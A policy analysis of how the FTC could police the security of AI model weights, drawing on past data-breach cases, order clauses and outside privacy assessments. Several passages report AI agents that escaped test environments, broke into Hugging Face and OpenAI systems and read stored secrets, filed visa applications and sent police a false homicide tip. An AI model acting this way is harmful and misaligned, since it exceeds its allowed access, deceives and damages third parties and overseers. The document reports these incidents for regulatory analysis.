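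Judging by the FTC's allegations, roughly 15 of the 47 cases in DFRLab's study, about a third, involved no known break-in. Six more are debatable, such as the case against GMR Transcription, whose files a search engine had indexed. Including those would raise the share to about 45%.

The 15 cases differ in where the weakness was:

| Location of the weakness | Companies |
|---|---|
| An app, program or device in customers' hands | BLU, Compete, Credit Karma, D-Link, Fandango, HTC America, Lenovo, Tapplock, Upromise, Zoom |
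| Cloud storage open to the internet | 1Health, SkyMed |
| Mainly the company's own systems and procedures | GeneLink, LifeLock, Microsoft |

In the first two rows, outsiders could find the problem by taking the product apart or stumbling on the storage. Model weights belong in the third row, which has only three cases. GeneLink and LifeLock were also under suspicion for their advertising, which the FTC challenged along with their security. GeneLink had advertised supplements supposedly matched to customers' genes, and LifeLock had exaggerated its protection against identity theft.

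An investigation opened for another reason may be the FTC's most promising way to find weaknesses in how an AI developer protects its weights when no theft is known. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Staff who demand documents about those incidents might come across such weaknesses, though they would have to recognize them.

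### When the intruder is a government

State attackers have been behind some of the largest thefts of customer data that the FTC has pursued. Intruders got into the Starwood hotel group's guest reservation database in July 2014. Marriott acquired the compromised system when it bought Starwood in 2016. The intruders went undetected until September 2018, when a security tool flagged an unusual query. By the FTC's count, the breach exposed 339 million guest records, including 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly blamed China.

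The FTC announced its case against Marriott in October 2024, ten years after the intruders first got in. Hotel records stay useful to a spy for a long time because people keep their names and birth dates. A frontier model would be badly out of date after ten years, so an order that late could protect only its successors.

In May 2017, intruders entered the network of Equifax, a credit bureau, through a flaw for which a fix had been available since March. Equifax itself discovered them about eleven weeks later, in late July, after it replaced an expired certificate that had stopped a monitoring device from reading encrypted traffic. The breach affected about 147 million people. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the consumer finance regulator and the states. Seven months later the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with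 the theft.

The FTC therefore did not need to know who the thieves were or find anyone using the stolen data. When the charges were announced, the FBI said it had no evidence that anyone had used the data. Notification laws had made the breach public because they covered the kind of data the thieves took. Starwood and Equifax show that a state intrusion can start an FTC case, but only if the intruders take customers' records.

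### The stolen Microsoft key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights. When someone logs in, an online service issues a digital token signed with a secret key, and other servers accept any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, obtained one of these keys. In May and June 2023 it forged tokens and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

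State Department security staff, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion in June 2023, because they had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used detailed logs that Microsoft at the time supplied only with its more expensive licenses, so a customer with a cheaper license would probably have missed the intrusion.

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired years earlier. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it sign tokens for government and business accounts. The board could not establish how or when the group had got the key. Microsoft had suggested in September 2023 that the key had leaked into a crash report, which the hackers later copied from an engineer's account. It then conceded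 that it had never found a crash report containing the key. Microsoft also lacked logs that could have shown the theft, and the FTC had faulted its record-keeping for Passport two decades earlier.

Senator Ron Wyden connected the two cases in July 2023, when he asked the FTC, the Justice Department and the government's cybersecurity agency to investigate Microsoft. The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer login service, the descendant of Passport. The Passport order expired in December 2022, before the hackers read the emails, but the key was created, and should have been retired, while the order was in force. Wyden wanted the FTC to examine whether Microsoft had violated the order, since a violation could have led to fines. No FTC case over the key is publicly known.

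Like model weights, a signing key is a secret file that belongs to the company, contains no customer's name, and still works for its owner after a thief copies it. Microsoft's customers learned that its key had been stolen because the thieves had to use it against Microsoft's own servers, where a careful customer could see the traces. Someone who steals model weights can run them on private machines and never touch the developer's systems again, so even a government with skilled security staff would have no log that showed the theft.

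The board also may not be there to investigate the next intrusion, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### What Uber hid from the FTC

The FTC may not learn of a new breach at a company even while it is investigating that company. In 2014 an intruder reached Uber's records using an access key that an engineer had posted online. DFRLab notes that the FTC criticized Uber for letting all its programs and engineers share a single key with full control over the data. During the FTC's investigation of that breach, Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified under oath to the agency about the company's security.

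Ten days later, in November 2016, hackers emailed Sullivan to say that Uber had been breached again. They had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant to reward honest researchers, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the victims or the FTC about the breach.

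In August 2017, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Uber over the first breach, unaware of the second. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the second breach that November. The FTC withdrew the settlement and negotiated a stricter one in 2018. It required Uber to report certain future breaches to the agency and to submit every outside assessment of its privacy program, not just the first. Uber paid the FTC nothing, because no final order had been in force when it hid the second breach, but it paid the states $148 million for failing to notify people.

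In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The threat of prosecution probably gives a security executive a stronger reason to be honest than anything in Section 5 does, and it would apply to executives at AI developers that are now answering the FTC's demands. But it applies only to people who know about a theft and hide it. Sullivan knew because the hackers wrote to him asking for money, and an intelligence service that has copied a model has no reason to contact anyone.

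### Why a weight theft can stay quiet

Fraud often exposes the theft of payment cards. Wyndham learned of its second break-in because guests complained about charges they had not made. Copying a model's weights produces no such charges, and the developer's service works as before, so customers have nothing to complain about.

A thief could reveal the theft by selling access to the model, but a government would gain little from such sales. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that a country such as Russia lacks the computing hardware and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The likely exception is a stolen model that performs well for its cost and that nobody else yet offers. Even then, the government would have to value the money more than the secrecy.

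State notification laws do not normally apply either, because weights are not personal information under their definitions. A developer might owe notice to a business customer under a contract, for example if the thief took a model trained on the customer's confidential files. Some state AI laws require incident reports, but those go to state officials. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyberattack that is material to investors. Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026, would come under that rule, and the theft of its weights, its most valuable asset, would very likely be material. But the U.S. attorney general can delay the disclosure for national security reasons, which are easy to imagine when the suspect is a foreign government.

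All these duties also depend on the developer noticing the theft. Terabytes leaving a network should be conspicuous, and a developer that limits and logs outgoing data has a reasonable chance of catching them. A developer with poor logs may find nothing, and if it later learns that someone else has its weights, it may, like Microsoft, be unable to say when they were taken. The FTC is therefore less likely to hear about a theft from a developer with weaker security.

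If a developer discovered a theft and kept telling customers that its weights had never left its control, the FTC would have a strong deception case. But the agency would still need an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor to reveal the theft.

### What AI developers have disclosed

OpenAI had an intrusion of this quieter kind in 2023. A hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

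OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell law enforcement either (Fox Business, *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, 2024). They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government (Verdict, *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023*, 2024). The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

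OpenAI's reason for staying silent closely follows the logic of the notification laws, and on the reported facts the company probably broke none of them. The same reason would also apply to a theft of model weights. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the executives were right about the hacker, because they had not asked the FBI to investigate.

No foreign government's theft of weights from a leading American developer has since become public. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful theft might not be visible from outside. In the nearest well-documented case, a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied files about the company's AI chips and data-center software, rather than weights, while working with Chinese technology firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The public learned of the theft from the Justice Department's prosecution.

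Developers have been more open about what their own models do. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. The agents did not steal model weights, but an outside attacker who found the same opening might have used such secrets to get further into OpenAI's systems.

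Even so, developers often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Outsiders could find them because the agents had left traces on other people's systems.

### The White House's reporting demand

The federal government began demanding incident reports from AI companies in October 2026, after Anthropic told officials that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On October 9, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark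 White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which called the process "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to report.

It is unclear whether the demand covers the theft of a model's weights. A literal reading would include it, since a theft is an incident involving the model. But the demand followed cases in which models had misbehaved, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as covering "rogue behavior". A developer that wanted to keep a theft quiet could argue that the demand did not apply.

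Later steps are consistent with both readings. The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That should include the theft of a model. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that focuses more narrowly on "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks its operator's restrictions without being told to. The guidance treats attacks on computer systems or information separately, and a weight theft would normally fall into that category.

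The guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs and an investigation of each incident's root cause. Both would also help a developer find out how its weights were taken. Detecting a theft quickly is harder. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. A foreign intelligence service trying to hide would probably take longer to find.

A reporting rule could give the FTC the starting point it now lacks, because the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force. A developer might hesitate to write a frank report for the same reason. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a regulator or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

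To encourage reporting, the task force urged agencies in November to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Media Monitor* describes the proposal as help for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. A developer robbed by a foreign government might fit the first description if the thieves had used AI. If the FTC followed the recommendation, it would learn about more thefts but have less freedom to act on them.

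Congress has already made a similar trade for critical infrastructure. A 2022 law will require companies in industries such as energy and banking to report serious cyberattacks to the government's cybersecurity agency, though the detailed rules were still pending in late September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The law bars regulators from taking enforcement action based solely on what a company discloses in such a report. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection, the FTC would need another source for the same facts before it could open a case.

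## What an FTC order requires and whom it binds

If the FTC wins or settles a case over a security failure, the wording of the order determines what the company must do. The agency reuses most of its wording from case to case, so a recent order against a school software company gives a fair idea of what a frontier AI developer could expect.

### The clauses of a current order

Illuminate Education keeps student records for schools, including information about disabilities and disciplinary incidents. From December 2021 to January 2022, hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to reach the data of about 10 million students. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate of numerous weaknesses as early as 2020. The company settled, and the FTC's final order (*In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*) dates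 from June 2026.

The order first bans Illuminate from misrepresenting how well it protects personal information or how soon it will tell schools about a breach. Section 5 already forbids such false statements, but a company that breaks an order can be fined.

Illuminate then has 90 days to set up a written security program and put a qualified employee in charge of it. That person must report to the board at least once a year, and within 30 days of a reportable breach. Every year the company must also write down foreseeable risks to its data and match its safeguards to the data's sensitivity and the likelihood of harm.

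The order names many of the safeguards. Illuminate must encrypt its databases, log access to its systems, and keep unsecured passwords and access keys off its network. It must end former employees' access within 30 days, which addresses the way the hackers got in. Staff need a second login factor that resists phishing, so codes sent by text message don't qualify. The company must scan for vulnerabilities every four months and run a penetration test every year. It must also delete student data it no longer needs. The FTC strengthened this requirement after public comments, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026).

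An outside assessor, whom an FTC official must approve, reviews the program every two years. Illuminate's chief information security officer must certify each year that the company has complied and that it has corrected or disclosed every serious violation it knows of. The officer can rely on colleagues' expertise if that is reasonable.

When the law requires Illuminate to notify another government body that someone may have accessed consumers' information, the company must send the FTC an incident report within 14 days of that notice. The FTC can also demand documents on 14 days' notice, interview employees who agree, and pose as a customer. The order lasts ten years. If the government sues over an alleged violation, the ten years start again unless the company wins.

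### Why "reasonable" was not enough

The FTC's older orders were much less specific. In 2016 it ordered LabMD, the medical testing company whose patient file had leaked, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' information. LabMD had stopped operating but still held patients' data. It appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit struck down the order on June 6, 2018.

The leak went back to 2005, when someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy. She shared her documents folder, and the patients' file was later stored there. The court suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. The agency instead listed seven general shortcomings and ordered an overhaul of the whole security program.

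To show the problem, the judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce its order. The agency tells a court that LabMD lacks a certain safeguard, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. Nothing in the order settles the question, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the judge has rewritten the order, and the FTC can come back to demand *y* and then *z* until the court is in effect running the company. At the time, a violation could cost up to $41,484 a day, and the judges thought fining a company under so vague an order might deny it due process.

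The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligent security had invaded patients' privacy and was therefore unfair. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order* pointed out that this left open whether the FTC can act against weak security that has caused no tangible harm.

The judges said that an unfair practice must violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The FTC had not named its source for such a policy, and the judges identified it as negligence law. If other courts agree, the FTC could win an unfairness case over stolen model weights only by showing that the developer owed a recognized legal duty to the people harmed and by proving their injury.

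The ruling is binding precedent only in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could choose the Eleventh. That is probably why the FTC changed its orders everywhere.

In *From Reasonable to Particular*, Adams compares FTC orders from before and after the LabMD ruling. In 2005 the FTC told the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to test and monitor its safeguards but left the method to the company. After the ruling, the FTC brought a case against Lightyear, whose unsecured storage device had exposed data on 12.5 million people. Adams counts seven specific measures in the corresponding part of Lightyear's order, including vulnerability tests every four months and encryption of Social Security numbers. A judge doesn't need to hear from rival experts to check whether a company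 has run a test in the past four months.

Adams also overstates the ruling's effect by describing it as the end of the reasonableness standard. The court limited what an order can require, and the FTC still accuses companies of unreasonable security, as it did in the Lightyear and Illuminate cases.

### From twenty years to ten

In December 2025 the FTC proposed an order against Illusory Systems, which ran Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. The company had advertised Nomad as "security-first". In August 2022 hackers exploited a flaw in Nomad's code and stole $186 million, according to the FTC.

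The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* protects consumers' financial assets rather than their personal information. Illusory must have a way to quickly pause any system that allows irreversible transfers. If pausing a system is technically infeasible, the executive in charge of security must explain why in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

Other parts of the order are vaguer. It requires "secure software development and testing practices" without specifying them, so experts could disagree about what the clause requires, as the LabMD judges described. Companies that settle give up the right to challenge the order, but Illusory could probably still argue in a penalty case that this clause is too vague to punish anyone for breaking.

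The Illuminate and Illusory orders both last ten years, half the usual term. The table compares them with the FTC's 2023 order against Drizly, the online alcohol marketplace:

| | Drizly (2023) | Illuminate (2026) | Illusory (proposed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Personal information | Personal information | Financial assets |
| Length | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Time to set up the program | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
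| New risk review after a breach | Within 30 days | Within 120 days | No separate deadline |
| Incident report to the FTC | Within 10 days of notifying another agency | Within 14 days of notifying another agency | Not required |
| Individual executive bound | Yes | No | No |

The shorter term could matter for a company with a long-lived weakness. With a ten-year term, Microsoft's Passport order would have ended in 2012, four years before the company created the signing key that Chinese hackers later obtained.

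### Drizly and its chief executive

In 2018 a Drizly employee posted the login details for the company's cloud account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Hackers used Drizly's servers to mine cryptocurrency until the company changed the login. According to the FTC, the incident alerted Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to the company's security problems, but they did not fix them. Drizly kept storing database credentials on GitHub and did not require two-factor authentication there.

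In 2020 a hacker got into a Drizly executive's GitHub account with a password the executive had also used for personal accounts. From there, the hacker reached the customer database and stole the personal information of about 2.5 million people, which criminals then offered for sale on two dark-web sites.

The FTC named Rellas as well as the company. In its complaint, as quoted in The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly and its CEO for cybersecurity failures*, the agency said he had hired senior executives for finance, legal affairs, marketing and several other functions but none for security.

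The FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* ended in a settlement that personally binds James Cory Rellas, Drizly's chief executive at the time, for ten years. If he is the majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security at another business that handles information from at least 25,000 consumers, he has 180 days to make sure it has a security program, with vulnerability tests every four months and a penetration test every year. He must also tell the FTC within 14 days when he changes jobs.

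Rellas's duties at later companies are lighter than Drizly's. He doesn't need to hire an outside assessor, and the order does not name specific safeguards, such as multifactor login, for those companies. The FTC could easily prove that he had skipped a penetration test, but after the LabMD ruling it would have trouble proving that his program was too weak.

Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against Drizly but objected to binding its chief executive, Rellas. CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable* quotes her as writing that, in most large companies, she would expect chief executives to have little involvement in the kind of practices at issue and no direct knowledge of them. The National Law Review also quotes her view that chief executives have "hundreds of issues" to deal with and that companies can judge better than regulators which risks need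 a chief executive's regular attention.

FTC Chair Khan (2022) replied for herself and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*. She wrote that running a big company is no excuse for putting other priorities ahead of legal duties. She also argued that the order should follow Rellas because executives sometimes move between companies despite a poor record.

Wilson's argument is better as a general caution than as a defense of Rellas. The FTC accused Rellas of failing to hire a security executive after a warning, and hiring senior executives is part of a chief executive's job. A chief executive who had hired a capable security chief and funded the work would have a much stronger defense.

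This was probably not the first privacy and security case in which the FTC had held a chief executive personally liable, although CyberScoop called it that. Khan's statement cites a 2021 case in which the FTC banned SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business.

### What a violation costs

The Drizly order includes no fine or refund. A first violation of Section 5 normally carries no civil penalty, but the FTC can seek one if a company breaks a specific agency rule, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains.

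As a further exception, if the FTC has ruled a practice unlawful in a contested case, it can seek penalties from another company that knowingly does the same thing. Settlements don't count, and nearly all data security cases are settled.

For decades the FTC got around this limit by asking federal courts to order refunds along with injunctions. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in April 2021 in *AMG*, a case about a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The Illusory order returns some money, but only what the company had already recovered from the theft. Those assets were worth about $37.5 million at the time of the breach, a fifth of what the hackers took.

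Breaking an order now costs up to $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The FTC set that figure in January 2025, and there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

At that daily rate, a single failure that lasted a year could cost about $19.4 million, roughly a quarter of the reported cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model. Several violations can cost much more, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking its order. But a developer that expected only one charge might find the fine cheaper than a safeguard that delayed its next model.

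### Clauses for model weights

The Illuminate order would do little to protect model weights if the FTC copied it unchanged, because it covers only information "from or about an individual consumer". Its network safeguards might help if weights and customer data shared a system, but a theft of weights alone would not trigger an incident report.

The FTC would have to write new definitions and safeguards to cover model weights. The Illusory order shows that the agency can protect something other than personal information, although the cryptocurrency in that case belonged to customers, whereas a developer owns its weights. An order covering weights would be easier to defend if the developer had made false claims about them, because courts expect an order to be reasonably related to the violation.

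The clauses below are a sketch of what such an order might say. The numbers are only examples.

| Subject | Possible clause | Closest existing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The order covers every copy of the weights of any model that the company has trained and not published | Illusory's coverage of financial assets |
| Claims | The company must not misrepresent how it protects weights, which attackers its defenses are meant to stop, or whether anyone has stolen them | Drizly's ban on misstating the extent of a breach |
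| Copies | The company keeps a list of every copy and deletes those it doesn't need | Illuminate's data inventory and deletion |
| Access | A second employee approves each request to read the weights, and the system logs it | Illuminate's access limits and logs |
| Outgoing data | Hardware limits how much data can leave the servers that hold weights to 1 gigabyte an hour | None |
| Emergency stop | Staff can cut outside connections within ten minutes, or an executive swears that this is infeasible | Illusory's pause control |
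| Theft | The company tells the FTC within 14 days of having reason to believe that someone has copied weights | Illuminate's incident reports |

The limit on outgoing data shows the advantage of a specific clause, because an inspector can measure the rate and a judge does not have to decide how good the developer's security is overall. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief restricted to 1 gigabyte an hour needs about 83 days to copy them over the network. At 10 gigabytes an hour, the theft takes just over eight days.

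A clause ordering the developer to "protect its weights against state attackers" would be nearly useless by comparison. Experts disagree about whether any defense can do that, so a court would face the kind of argument that the LabMD judges thought impossible to resolve. An order can require measures that make a state's attack harder, but the FTC could not realistically enforce a promise that those measures will stop it.

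Specific clauses go out of date. A ten-year order requiring regular password changes, for example, would have kept a bad practice in place even after the FTC questioned it. The Drizly and Illuminate orders let the company replace multifactor login with an equally secure method if the FTC approves it in writing. An order on model weights could allow this for every safeguard it names, but the FTC would then need staff who could judge whether the replacement was as good.

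FTC orders are public, so an order that specified the exact limit on outgoing data might help a thief. The agency could put such figures in a confidential appendix, as it does in some merger orders.

An order against an AI developer would also have to cover the cloud companies that run many of the models. Under its order, Illuminate must choose capable service providers and require safeguards in their contracts. A developer could accept the same duty, but it might have little power to make a company like Amazon or Google rebuild a data center.

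### Binding a developer's chief executive

A personal order would matter most when good security conflicts with the developer's plans. The head of a large AI company probably doesn't know which servers need updates, so Wilson's objection would have some force in a case about a missed update. But strong protection for weights can slow research or delay a release, and the chief executive usually decides whether to accept those delays.

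A fine of $53,088 a day would also worry an individual much more than a large company. The FTC could add a yearly certification by the chief executive, as it did in the Illusory order. If the executive had to swear to it, a deliberate lie could lead to prosecution. The executive could still rely on what the security staff reported, so the certification would do little about undiscovered problems.

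The order would also bind the executive at a new company, which is useful in an industry where senior people often leave to start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. But Rellas's 25,000-consumer threshold would be wrong here, because a new AI company can hold valuable model weights before it has any customers. The order should instead apply wherever the executive runs a company that trains models using more than a stated amount of computing power. It should also name the safeguards the new company needs, since Rellas's order leaves them almost entirely to him.

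## How outside assessments work and what they miss

The FTC leaves most of the checking on companies under its orders to outside assessors. When the agency settled with Google and Facebook over privacy in 2011, David Vladeck, who then ran its consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. Another official predicted that a review could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018), a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, compared these statements with the assessors' later reports and concluded that the reviews were "woefully inadequate".

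The best-documented assessments come from these two privacy orders. The FTC used a similar clause in its data security orders, so these assessments are a fair guide to what an AI developer's assessor might have done before the agency tightened its rules in 2019.

### From the contract to the report

The company chooses the assessor, signs the contract and pays the bill. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. When FTC staff had questions about PwC's 2015 report, they wrote to Facebook. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC.

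The assessor and the company then decide what the review will cover. The orders gave little guidance on this beyond requiring generally accepted professional procedures and standards. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its privacy program consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. An assertion is a statement by management about what the program achieves. A control is a policy or procedure meant to deal with a risk, such as a background check on new staff.

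The assessor then tests the controls, usually on samples. Google's assessor listed its methods as inquiry, observation, inspection and examination. Gray warns that these words can sound stricter than the work they describe. An "inquiry" might mean asking an employee whether a control exists, and an "examination" might mean confirming that the company has posted a privacy policy.

At the end, the assessor gives an opinion. Both Google's and Facebook's assessors concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In each case, that one sentence covered the whole company for the whole assessment period.

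Few people read the assessments. Companies normally had to send the FTC their first one, but some orders, including Facebook's, required them to send later ones only if the agency asked. The public could see a heavily redacted version, often only after someone filed a freedom of information request.

### How an assessment can go in a circle

Google and Facebook both used attestation, a form of assessment in which the assessor gives an opinion on management's statements about the company's controls. Gray objects that this can be circular. Management states that the company has a reasonable privacy program, and the assessor relies on that statement to certify that it does.

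Google's privacy program had seven points: a written program, employees who worked on it, a process for assessing risks, procedures for dealing with them, a way to monitor the program, contracts with capable outside firms, and a practice of adjusting the program when the business changed. The assessor looked for some evidence of each. For example, it confirmed that Google trained some employees in privacy and had a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

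A company could satisfy all seven points while misleading its users. The FTC accused Google of misrepresenting how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle the charges. Google's first assessment covered the same period, but Gray found no mention of the matter in the released text.

Hoofnagle (2016), a law professor, had already criticized the system in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* after studying the reports on Google and the camera seller TRENDnet. Hoofnagle argued that many policymakers wrongly think assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, and that this confusion lets both the FTC and the companies oversell them. According to IAPP, an auditor measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessor certifies that the company meets a standard the company set for itself. The security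 expert Alec Muffett, quoted by Gizmodo, compared this to a high jumper who designs the bar, writes down its height and then gets a certificate for clearing it.

The circularity can be avoided. Gray accepts that an attestation with detailed enough statements would look very much like an audit. An assessor can check a statement such as "we remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours" but has almost nothing to check in "we manage access risks." But the company writes the statements, and it can pass more easily if they are vague.

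Even a precise statement can get a weak check. Gray gives the example of a company that requires strong passwords. One reviewer reads the policy and confirms that it exists. Another tests whether the system allows them to create an account with a weak password.

A review of Uber that the company published in early 2015 shows what the first approach can miss. Uber had hired the reviewers without an FTC order, and they wrote that a technical audit of its data security controls was outside their scope. They read policies, interviewed employees and concluded that Uber had a data security program "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' data. Even excellent written policies would not have stopped the 2014 intruder, who used a key that an engineer had posted online.

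### Facebook's clean report

In 2014 an outside researcher's quiz app began collecting data from its users and their Facebook friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC (2018) puts the number of affected Facebook users at 87 million. Facebook knew about the transfer in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

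PwC's next report, covering February 2015 to February 2017, found Facebook's privacy controls effective. More than half of its 54 pages were completely blacked out in the public copy. That copy didn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). Either Facebook didn't tell PwC, and the review depended too heavily on the client's candor, or PwC knew that an app had passed on millions of people's data and still found the controls effective.

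PwC based its opinion on the privacy program as Facebook's management had described it, and by that standard the opinion may have been right. Facebook's platform at the time let apps collect information about users' friends, so the controls could have worked as described while apps still collected that data.

An assessor can also find a problem and let it pass. According to a New York Times report cited by IAPP, Facebook had failed to police how its partners handled user data, and an assessor working under the FTC order had found the problem but dismissed it.

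FTC staff did notice a gap in PwC's work. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018) show that they questioned whether the 2015 report covered the companies Facebook was buying. PwC replied that it had left out any that still operated independently, because the order required a privacy program only for Facebook itself. It had tested Facebook's controls where those companies used them. When the staff raised much the same question about the 2017 report, PwC answered in a short letter that Facebook's explanation was consistent with its report.

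An AI developer could similarly limit an assessment to its own offices and staff, but that assessment would provide little evidence about the security of weights held in a cloud company's data center.

In 2019 the government charged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address privacy risks. That charge is hard to reconcile with PwC's clean opinion. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting the charges. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge has since ordered Facebook's parent company, Meta, to pay $25 billion over false statements about privacy, including some made after the scandal. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

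### Upromise and Wyndham

The FTC can punish a company for getting an inadequate assessment. Upromise, a rewards service that helps families save for college, came under an order in 2012 after its browser toolbar collected more personal information than it had disclosed. In 2017 the government alleged that Upromise had violated the order, partly by submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". Upromise paid $500,000 under a new settlement, which also required it to get the FTC's advance approval for the assessor and for the scope and design of later assessments.

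That is a useful precedent for model weights because a developer and its assessor could otherwise agree to examine only the systems that are easiest to defend. But the penalty came five years after the original order, so it is better for the FTC to reject a narrow plan before the assessor starts work.

With Wyndham, the FTC tried relying on somebody else's standard. The hotel group settled in December 2015, a few months after losing its appeal, and agreed to a yearly assessment against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the big card companies created. The assessor also had to certify that Wyndham treated its franchised hotels' networks as untrusted and followed a formal process for assessing risk. If Wyndham obtained these certifications, it was considered to have met the order's requirement for a security program.

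This deals with the circularity, because Wyndham did not write the standard. But it also gives the company a safe harbor. If hackers broke in through a weakness that the standard didn't cover, Wyndham could point to its certificate, and the FTC would struggle to show that the company had violated that part of the order. Gray wanted the FTC to make clear that an assessment alone does not protect a company. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen took nearly the opposite view in the LifeLock case, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

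The Wyndham approach would be harder to use for model weights because the standard for the strongest protection is still a draft. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate would be a poor substitute because that standard lets a company choose its controls based on its own risk assessment.

### What the FTC changed

By March 2019 the FTC was reviewing its approach, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The FTC rewrote the assessment clause in seven data security orders that year, including those against Equifax and D-Link. Assessors now had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, keep their documents and hand them over when the FTC asked. The agency could also refuse to approve an assessor before each two-year review and make the company hire another.

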